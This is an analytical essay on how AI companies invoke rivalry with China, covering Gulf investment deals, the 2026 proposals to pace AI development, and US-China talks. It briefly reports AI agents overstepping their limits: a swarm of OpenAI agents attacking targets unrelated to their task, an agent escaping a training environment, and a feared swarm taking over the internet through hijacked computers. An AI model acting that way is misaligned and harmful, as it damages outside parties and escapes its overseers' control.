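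OpenAI says that data centres inside a country support the "sovereignty of a country's data", which in practice means that local law applies to the data. That may protect citizens of Estonia or Germany from a foreign government, but in the Emirates it could make it easier for the state to demand people's conversations. Emirati law allows sentences of life in prison or death for speech that damages "national unity". No public evidence shows that the government has used local law to obtain anyone's chats from these data centres.

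Most of what OpenAI has sold to Abu Dhabi so far looks harmless. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman met the crown prince there on 2 November 2026, when OpenAI signed four agreements. Under one of them, OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against the rules, starting with food imports, and officials make the final decisions. Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will bring the models to government offices, businesses and schools. None of this is repression, but OpenAI would be reluctant to offend a government customer that has come to depend on it for paperwork.

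OpenAI has since come closer to admitting the difficulty. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* says that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For these partners, strategic alignment with the United States may count but should not be decisive, and OpenAI would also consider democratic government, human rights and oversight. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, which it defines partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. That definition works well in a country where courts and legislatures authorise and limit surveillance, but in the Emirates the rulers can authorise whatever they like. If OpenAI applied its other criteria strictly, it could hardly supply the Emirati security services, but it has not published a decision about them.

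In May 2025, Lehane told Fox Business that the project would develop AI within "democratic rails" (*Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*). He spoke to Axios that month of leading as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails" (*OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi*, 2025). The terms of the deal support only the description he gave to Axios, because they make the Emirates more dependent on America and less on China but do not change their government.

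It is reasonable to argue that American AI is better for Emiratis than the alternative. Emiratis with ChatGPT can learn more than those with only a state-approved or Chinese chatbot, and an American company is more likely than a Chinese one to face awkward questions at home about how its partner behaves. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that American AI would prevent their government from using AI to amass control.

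### From refusing Saudi money to the July 2025 memo

Anthropic's first public decision about Gulf money came in March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of nearly 8% in the company. CNBC reported that Anthropic's founders could object to buyers and had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. They did not rule out the United Arab Emirates, and a company linked to Mubadala, an Emirati state investor, bought nearly $500 million of the shares, or about 3% of Anthropic at the sale price. The shares carried no votes, and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic. Still, the sale gave an Emirati state-linked investor a stake in the company more than a year before Amodei decided to seek money in the Gulf.

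He told his staff about that decision in a July 2025 Slack message, which WIRED published. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was, unfortunately, a difficult principle to run a business on, and said he wasn't thrilled about it.

Amodei began by estimating the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. That was about twenty times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. He thought that without this capital Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". OpenAI and xAI were already taking money from the region. Amodei's whole strategy depended on staying at the frontier, because he believed a company that worried about safety could do little good if it fell behind.

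Amodei then distinguished taking Gulf money from building data centres there. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, as it opposed selling chips to China, because an autocrat with enough computing power could gain military strength or leverage over democracies. Amodei wanted purely financial investment, which would give shareholders profits but no chips, and meant to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else.

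The distinction is sound but incomplete. A government can seize a data centre on its soil overnight, whereas owning a few of Anthropic's shares would not let it seize the company's computers in America. But Amodei admitted that a Gulf government could still gain "some soft power" over Anthropic if the company hoped for more of its money in later rounds. He worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions, and proposed to refuse any that the investors requested. He also accepted that the investments would enrich dictators.

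Amodei expected outsiders to accuse him of hypocrisy, and dismissed this as a "Comms Headache". He argued that a company can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and, if nobody adopts it, still do what it would forbid. This is a fair reply in general. Someone who supports higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what he owes, because paying extra alone would achieve almost nothing. Likewise, if Anthropic alone refused Gulf money, OpenAI and xAI would still take it and might pull ahead.

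But Anthropic did not follow the same reasoning with China. In the first week of September 2025, it announced a $13 billion funding round that included the Qatar Investment Authority. The same week, it cut off Chinese-owned customers whom its competitors could still serve, partly because Chinese law could make those customers share data with the security services. That worry applies at least as strongly to G42, whose chairman runs the Emirates' national security. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that staff at both G42 and MGX can use Claude.

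### Amodei's public warnings before and after the memo

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, both to avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians" and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Taking Qatari or Emirati money is compatible with the first aim, because neither state could overpower the United States. It is harder to reconcile with the second, because it sends profits to governments that jail their critics.

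He was more precise after the memo. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that undemocratic countries with large data centres but no frontier labs were a lesser danger than China, though their governments might seize the computers. He had given his staff the same argument about data centres, and that consistency counts in his favour. He said much less in public than he had on Slack about the moral downside of taking the money.

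In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that America and its allies must stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". The paper did not mention that one of the company's investors, the Emirati firm MGX, belonged to another authoritarian government. MGX took part in a new funding round within weeks. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Emirati stake suggested "a cynical policy position" rather than a sincere passion for democracy. He attributed the company's nationalist language to a wish to avoid regulation. That explanation fits Anthropic badly, because the company has asked for compulsory tests since 2023 and paid for a campaign to protect state AI laws. But Tokson's complaint that Anthropic is selective in its concern about authoritarian governments is fair.

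The memo is hard to explain as simple cynicism. An opportunist would have no reason to tell his employees that a deal will enrich dictators when he could have called the Gulf states valued partners. Motivated reasoning only partly explains the decision, since people who deceive themselves usually stop seeing the downside, and Amodei described it plainly. He seems to have held a principle, found that it had become expensive, and given up the part that cost the most. He kept the part about data centres, which was cheaper for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI because Amazon and Google were already supplying Anthropic with computing power.

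### What the Gulf funds paid, and what they can influence

Anthropic named the Qatari fund as a "significant" investor in the September 2025 round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). In February 2026 MGX co-led a $30 billion round, behind the Singaporean fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* (2026). Two days before the announcement, MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). MGX invested again in May, in a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

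Amodei was right that dictators would profit. If MGX paid $500 million in February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, it bought about 0.13% of the company. By May those shares would have been worth almost $1.2 billion, a gain of nearly $700 million.

They got very little formal power in return. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's prospectus also describes two ordinary classes of shares. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares, which mainly belong to strategic business partners, have none. Even if all of MGX's shares in the example carried votes, they would amount to less than 0.07% of the total. Any influence would have to come from Anthropic's hope of further investment, which should matter less now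 that the company can raise money on the stock market.

Anthropic may also have had little need for Gulf money. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion in all as of late October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. If Gulf funds had supplied $5 billion of that, an invented but generous figure, Anthropic would still have had $126 billion without them. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company was far smaller and losing money. He was also writing about access to capital over many years, and Anthropic has since committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate. But he accepted a moral downside that he considered real, and so far the Gulf money has added only a little to the company's ample capital.

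For OpenAI, Abu Dhabi has probably mattered more. MGX helped launch Stargate, and OpenAI was still well short of its $30 billion target in November 2026. OpenAI also needs foreign customers to justify its spending on data centres, and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called global expansion one key to making those investments pay off.

### xAI and Microsoft

xAI has the widest range of Gulf backers. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority both own shares in it, and so does Humain, the company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 xAI and Humain also announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Musk's company has therefore taken money from the state that Anthropic turned away in 2024, and agreed to the kind of project that Amodei rejected in 2025.

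Microsoft depends much less on Gulf capital, since it can pay for data centres out of its profits. It went to the Gulf for customers and partners. In September 2024, five months after it invested in G42, it joined MGX and BlackRock in launching a fund that could invest up to $100 billion in data centres and power supplies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators in May 2025 that the race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Under this market-share version of the race claim, the Gulf is a market worth winning whatever its form of government.

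### Whether the Gulf would turn to China

The best defence of Stargate UAE and similar projects is that the Gulf states will get AI from somebody. They have cheap energy, plenty of money and governments determined to reduce their dependence on oil. If American companies refuse to supply them, Chinese companies will do so, and China will gain revenue, influence and perhaps a base from which to serve Africa and South Asia. Chinese suppliers would also set no conditions about surveillance, so an American refusal would not help Emirati dissidents. On this account, even someone who hates autocracy should prefer the American deal.

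The defence is plausible because G42 had Chinese partners and gave them up in return for American technology. The safeguards also have some value, since the American government can withhold chip licences if it catches G42 passing technology to Beijing. Critics worry that it might fail to detect some transfers.

But China could not have supplied a project on this scale. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese companies wanted nearly all of them. The Emirates' allowance of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year was two and a half times as large, and Nvidia's chips were better. China can offer anyone open-weight models, which are useful to an Emirati ministry but still need chips to run on. The Gulf states might have bought from Huawei later, once it could make enough, but in 2025 the realistic alternative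 to a five-gigawatt campus with American chips was a much smaller campus.

If so, the American side had a strong bargaining position, which it used to make the Emirates cut ties with China and invest in the United States. It could also have asked for safeguards for people in the Emirates, such as independent audits of how the security services use AI. The Emirates might have refused, but no public record suggests that OpenAI or the administration asked.

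The larger problem with the argument is that it would justify almost any sale, including surveillance cameras for a police state, since China will supply them if America doesn't. Nvidia even uses it to defend selling chips to China, arguing that Huawei will gain if Washington stops the sales. A company that relies on the argument in good faith should be able to name a deal it would refuse even though a Chinese competitor would accept. Amodei does so in his memo, where he says he would not build data centres in the Gulf. OpenAI has published standards for refusing a partner, but no example of a Gulf project that failed them.

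The argument also works only for goods that China could sell. When a lab turns down an investment from MGX, China gains no customer, and the money probably goes to another American lab. Amodei did not claim otherwise, and said instead that Anthropic would fall behind its competitors without the money. That is a commercial reason, although he believed the world would be safer if Anthropic kept up.

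### How the predictions fit each company

OpenAI's conduct does not fit opposition to authoritarian AI in general. A company with that motive would not have chosen the Emirates as the first partner in a programme for democratic AI, or would at least have asked their government for some concession to its people. Rivalry with China explains the project much better, and commercial interest explains it equally well. The China conditions don't favour either explanation, because the American government would have insisted on them whatever OpenAI wanted. The special ChatGPT for Emirati officials slightly favours commercial interest, because adjusting a chatbot to a monarchy's speech rules doesn't weaken China unless the Emirates would otherwise have bought a Chinese one.

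xAI's deals fit commercial interest most simply. Microsoft's fit it too, although Smith's argument about adoption would lead to the same deals if he sincerely believed it.

Anthropic fits none of the predictions well. It refused Saudi money in 2024, accepted Qatari and Emirati money from 2025, and opposed Gulf data centres throughout. Opposition to autocracy in itself would explain the refusal and the position on data centres, but not the decision to accept Qatari and Emirati money. If the company cared only about rivalry with China, it would have had no reason to turn away Saudi Arabia or to call the gains of Gulf rulers a "real downside". A purely commercial company would have taken the Saudi money, though refusing it cost Anthropic little because the proceeds would have gone to FTX's creditors.

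The most likely explanation is that Amodei dislikes all autocracies but fears only China enough to accept large costs. Anthropic gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, by its own account, when it banned Chinese-owned customers, yet it accepted what was probably a similar amount from the Emirati investor MGX in February 2026. However, Amodei expected the Gulf to provide many billions, so he may have thought that refusing Gulf money would be a much larger sacrifice than losing the Chinese revenue.

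His promise to refuse if Gulf investors ask for more than shares has not yet been seriously tested in public. Anthropic was not a partner in Stargate UAE and appears to have kept its data centres out of the region, but it has also had plenty of money and other places to build. If power in the United States became scarce and a Gulf government offered several gigawatts within a year, a refusal would be much stronger evidence of conviction than anything Anthropic has done in the Gulf so far.

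## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed that the industry slow down. For years they had told Washington that America must not lose its lead in AI. Their proposals are a strong test of what they believe because, by their own argument, a slowdown could let China catch up, whereas refusing a customer or a contract only costs a company money.

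A leader who feared China above all should reject any slowdown that Chinese labs don't join. A leader more afraid of losing control of AI would accept a smaller lead over China and start slowing down before everyone else agreed. A leader following his commercial interest would support a slowdown that bound his competitors at least as tightly as his own company, and would cite China as a reason to oppose any other kind.

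Slowing down can be consistent with the race claim. Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a long lead so that it could give up part of it to work on safety, and Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that chip controls would give America room to regulate its own companies. The test for people who argued this way is whether they are willing to give up some of that lead.

### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for pacing, which meant improving models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, without stopping training. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12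 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

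His plan had three steps. Anthropic would take the first on its own by giving outside evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to the access employees have. In the second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check that the other was complying.

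Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China's hands, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, the American lead shrinks unless something else holds the Chinese labs back. The demand is therefore part of the plan, but Amodei had been making it long before he wanted to slow down. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting chip controls "aren't really opposed."

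Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice either the companies' commercial advantage or America's lead, so by his own account he was not choosing safety over the contest with China. This makes the essay weaker evidence than its title suggests. Still, the September plan was a real change from May, when Anthropic described America's main task as avoiding "squandering our advantage" and proposed nothing that would make American labs use that advantage for safety.

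### The reaction in Beijing

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony". The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, carried the remark and interviewed three Chinese researchers. According to Stan, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said that Amodei was openly trying to hold China back while admitting he would eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business once people see AI as deciding a nation's security.

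Xiang describes the plan accurately, but the two aims can go together. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while the West restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Unlike this plan, though, Washington's approach did not make those restrictions part of a plan for both sides to slow down. Beijing could reasonably ask what it would gain from an agreement that left it behind for good.

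Xiao's point about competition is harder to answer. Limits on American labs alone would help Moonshot and DeepSeek win customers, and chip controls would remove much of that advantage. The controls therefore protect Anthropic's business as well as America's lead, and the essay doesn't show which Amodei cares about more. However, a company that only wanted protection from Chinese competitors could have kept asking for chip controls, as Anthropic did in May, without proposing limits on itself.

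The ministry has its own interest, because China wants the chips. It attacked Amodei's motives without saying whether the danger he described was real. Two months later a writer in the Party's journal *Qiushi* warned of much the same danger, so some people in the Chinese system evidently share the fear while rejecting the plan.

### The second essay and Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block the training or release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.

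Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

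Amodei again refused to go further. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, estimated how much time these steps would buy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it put the effect of the six-week delay at a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though it thought this was slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The waiting periods matter more if companies keep to them throughout the period when AI takes over AI research:

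| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If Chinese labs lost no time, the pretraining delay would use up about 1% of that lead, the 14-day wait up to 13%, and the 60 to 90-day wait between 50% and 70%. These percentages overstate the loss, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would slow down somewhat too. But they show that Anthropic has so far risked very little of America's lead, while the law Amodei proposes would put a good deal of it at risk. His support for such a law is better evidence that he would accept a smaller lead for the sake of safety than the delay is, although he gives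 up nothing until Congress acts.

The delay could hurt Anthropic's business more than America's position in the race. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would raise revenue by 10%. At the third quarter's rate of about $67 billion a year, releasing it six weeks later would lose the company about $770 million. Competitors might also win customers in those weeks and keep them. But the loss could be smaller, because Anthropic can use the idle training chips to serve customers or run other research, and starting training later doesn't always delay the release by as much. Holding back finished models probably costs more, but a company whose filters aren't ready also has ordinary reasons to do that, such as avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment.

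Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. He reasoned the same way about Gulf money, when he supported a restriction for everyone but would not take on all of the disadvantage alone. With the waiting period, however, he did start before the other companies.

### Whether America can afford to slow down

If China really is the reason not to slow down further, it matters how much time America has to spare. Parrack thinks it has plenty, based on his analysis for the research group Forethought, which relies on America's advantage of about 9 to 1 in computing power. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only its effect on national security. The pacing he considers would limit research but leave companies free to sell and use their existing models.

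His first reason is that rushing causes delays, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Second, a lead is worth little if China can steal it, and American labs could use a slower period to protect their models from spies. Third, a country with nine times its rival's computing power can match the rival's research and still have far more left over. If China has 1 unit of computing power and spends half of it on research, America can match that and keep 8.5 of its 9 units for other uses. China would have 0.5 left, so America could run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces.

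Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips, if export controls failed, or if America misjudged its lead and fell behind. The failure of export controls would weaken his case most, because it depends almost entirely on chips. This supports Amodei's decision to pair pacing with chip controls. Parrack's case also assumes that research can use more chips almost without limit, but a Chinese lab with a better idea might need fewer.

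*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei makes a shorter version of the same argument. He says that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he backs three bills to tighten controls on chips. But if America can safely take precautions, fear of China cannot explain why Anthropic's first delay was six weeks rather than six months. Competition from OpenAI and Google explains it better, since either could take Anthropic's customers long before a Chinese lab overtook the American ones.

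Lifland and his colleagues also fear a Chinese lead, but they conclude from China's closeness to America in AI that America should bargain early. They think making superintelligence safe would require slowing development for many years, far longer than America's lead, so America would need a deal with Beijing. They want America to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever America offered, they would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

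### What Altman told his staff and what he told the public

Altman's position changed quickly in September. On 3 September, at a summit where the US government was promoting American AI to foreign technology ministers, he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists" and criticised the use of "doomerism" to gain power (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Five days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By 11 September Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might slow down with other labs, though he might not get them to agree.

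Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A slowdown in research would have freed chips for paying customers, so it would have hurt OpenAI less then than at most other times.

Altman gave the idea stronger support in public. He backed Amodei's call for pacing and said that it would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control it. On 23 September he called for global standards at the United Nations Security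 Council and said that OpenAI would slow down, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

In mid-October Altman spoke to his employees again. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported the meeting on 19 October, relying on two people with knowledge of it, and Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) summarises that report in detail. Altman described three possible outcomes. An international body like the atomic energy agency could inspect the most powerful models. The leading labs could merge, an idea he named after Demis Hassabis. Or one company could get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else, in his words "melt everyone else’s GPUs" (the chips that run AI), as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

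He favoured inspection and firmly opposed the third outcome. But he said that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for others to agree.

He preferred international inspection in both his public and private statements. Huxiu reports that he had complained internally about how few workable ideas anyone had for limiting speed, which suggests he was not feigning interest for diplomats. The statements differ on whether OpenAI would slow down first. He told the Security Council that it would, but a few weeks later he told his staff that it could not give up ground. He could reconcile the two positions if OpenAI paused for particular safety problems and otherwise competed hard, but diplomats who heard only the first statement would have expected more than that.

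In Huxiu's account, Altman thought OpenAI must not fall behind Anthropic and its other competitors. That part of the account does not mention China, though a fuller record might, and employees already know that Chinese labs exist. The omission fits the founders' early correspondence, in which Google came up constantly and China almost never. Judging by leaks, Altman's urgency about winning in his talks with staff has mostly concerned other American companies.

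### OpenAI's call for limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that competition gives people choice and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, but that people must also stay in control.

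They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Someone who feared above all that China would build it first would find that hard to write, because a lab that never built it would leave China free to do so. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

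OpenAI argued that labs need shared rules because a cautious lab would otherwise be left behind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the same point to MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) summarises the interview as saying that he thought the labs truly wanted to slow down, but that a lab slowing down alone might hand control of the technology to whoever carried on. He wanted labs to compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied that labs could game this measure too and that it misses much of what a model can do.

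OpenAI has lost more time than Anthropic. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment, and it cancelled a release later that month. But it made these decisions after accidents and poor test results. A cautious company that cared only about its commercial interests would also have stopped, because another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits and harsh regulation. Anthropic's delay was shorter but less forced, so each day of it is somewhat better evidence of conviction.

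### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2024, Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" so that democratic AI would prevail (Axios, 2024). Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, he wanted Trump and Xi to make a deal on AI. He said the two would share the Nobel Peace Prize if they could agree, and he thought the text might fit on a single page.

In *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026), Altman described what an agreement between the United States and China should contain. Both countries would accept rules for developing, testing and monitoring models, and either the two governments or an international body would oversee them. He understood why each side feared the other would get superintelligence first, but said that "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk" to win. He doubted that a ban on AI that improves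 itself would be enough.

This is a better argument than Altman's 2024 one because it treats China's fear of America as equally real. But he was also appealing to a president who badly wants the prize, and Altman has often told officials what they want to hear. The proposal also puts OpenAI at little disadvantage, since a treaty that bound Chinese labs would also bind Anthropic and Google.

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) explains why a one-page text might not be enough. In May the two governments agreed to restart official AI talks, which they had not held since 2024. American officials hoped for at least one dedicated round before Xi arrived, but instead a single meeting covered both AI and trade. A short text can state that nobody should build uncontrollable AI, but most of the difficulty is in checking what happens inside data centres that each side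 wants to keep secret.

The September meeting did produce a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded it in a footnote to his second essay and welcomed further cooperation, while insisting in the main text that America keep its export controls. Someone who invoked China only to frighten people would have had little reason to welcome the hotline or further cooperation, but praise in a footnote also required almost nothing of him. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman responded in a similar spirit to the White House's own accord with the AI companies, calling it "much better than nothing".

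### Fear, a lead worth protecting, or a share sale

Fear of losing control of AI best explains the timing of the proposals. By September, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company and AI was speeding up its own development. Many of the labs' employees were alarmed. Constantin mentions an earlier call by 1,134 staff at frontier labs in July, and after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to slow down even if China is close behind. The employees' fear may be sincere, but a chief executive could also have supported slowing down partly to keep them.

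The Chinese explanation, that Anthropic is protecting a lead, is partly right. A slowdown that binds every company tends to preserve their ranking, and Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about the company's American competitors. Rules on pace could also save the labs money if they now spend heavily just to keep up with one another. But this explanation fits Altman less well, because he supported pacing while Anthropic was beating his company. It also does not easily explain the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law, which would use up much of the lead over China he is supposedly protecting.

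Anthropic's share sale gives a third possible motive. Amodei published his first essay about ten weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Karpf notes that the company was telling investors about more than $30 trillion in potential revenue while Amodei warned about the technology. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet also advertises the product, and a reputation for caution reassures the large companies that buy it.

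Yet a call to slow down would normally make it harder to sell shares in a company whose price depends on rapid growth. The timing is more suspicious than the first essay itself. Before the sale, Amodei committed Anthropic to evaluators, who cost little, and he announced the delay only after investors had paid. One innocent explanation is that American securities law discourages companies from making important announcements while selling shares. The delay was also so short that announcing it earlier might not have changed many investors' minds.

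Karpf's main objection is that Amodei, as one company's chief executive, should not decide how fast the whole industry moves, whatever his motives. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by proposing that the government have the power to test and block models. Mowshowitz still doubts Anthropic's larger strategy of racing towards superintelligence in the hope of making its competitors more careful, because doing so also speeds them up.

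The proposals are fairly good evidence that Amodei fears losing control of AI. They are weaker evidence that Altman does, because he has changed his position more often and named fewer specific limits. They show less about either man's view of China, because neither has yet accepted a slowdown large enough to endanger America's lead.

### China as a reason for rules and a limit on them

In Amodei's argument, the threat from China now both justifies the chip controls meant to allow time for regulation and limits how long American labs may wait. Nobody can say exactly how large a lead is safe, so he can decide where that limit falls.

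*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that, a week after his second essay, Anthropic's CEO no longer refused a pause outright. He said he would support one as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but warned against America delaying alone. Such a freeze would meet his objection about authoritarian states, but it would still deprive people of AI's benefits, which was his other objection. China therefore seems to have been the more important reason. But the condition is very hard to meet, so he can promise to support a freeze with little risk of having to carry it out.

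OpenAI has changed how it uses China in its policy arguments. In 2025 Lehane cited Chinese competition as a reason to exempt the company from state safety rules. In 2026 Altman cited the danger of a race with China as a reason for both governments to adopt rules together. Under either proposal, OpenAI would avoid rules that don't bind its competitors, as a company acting on commercial interest would want. Someone who sincerely believed that slowing down alone would achieve nothing would want the same.

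Amodei takes a clearer risk on pre-emption. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm their models do. A leader who cited China mainly to escape regulation would have asked for the opposite on both points, as OpenAI did in 2025.

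## How each company's position on China compares with its business

Nvidia and Anthropic take opposite positions on selling chips to China, and each position suits the company's business. If companies' positions suited their businesses across the industry, that would be some evidence that commercial interest shapes what they say about China.

The table compares six AI companies with Nvidia and gives each company's latest clear position. All seven depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so a war over the island would hurt them.

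| Company | Main revenue | Exposure to China | Chip exports to China | Open-weight models | Use of the race claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and model access (2026) | Blocks users there (2024); reported contract with the Chinese manufacturer Luxshare (2025) | For strict controls (March 2025), quiet (October 2026), for a push in Congress (November 2026) | Sells closed models, released gpt-oss (August 2025) | Against state AI laws (2025), for a deal with Beijing (2026) |
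| Anthropic | Model access for businesses (2026) | Bars Chinese-owned customers (2025) | Tighten controls (2026) | Releases none; wants compulsory tests but no ban (July 2026) | For chip controls, against America pausing alone (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising and cloud (2026) | Chinese exporters buy Google's ads (2024) | Lighten the burden on cloud firms (March 2025) | Sells closed Gemini, gives away Gemma (since 2024) | Rare; against remedies in an antitrust case (April 2025) |
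| Microsoft | Software and cloud (2026) | About 1.5% of revenue (2024); research lab in Beijing (since 1998) | Serve American buyers first (November 2025) | Signed a letter in favour (July 2026) | For exports of American AI (May 2025) |
| Meta | Advertising (2026) | $18.4 billion from Chinese advertisers (2024) | Its trade group resists tighter controls (2026) | Gave away Llama (from 2023), closed its newest model (April 2026), signed the letter (July 2026) | Against privacy rules (2018) and state AI laws (2025) |
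| xAI | Grok subscriptions and model access (2026) | Musk's Tesla earned $20.9 billion there (2024) | No clear position (2026) | Released Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Warns about China's electricity supply (January 2026) |
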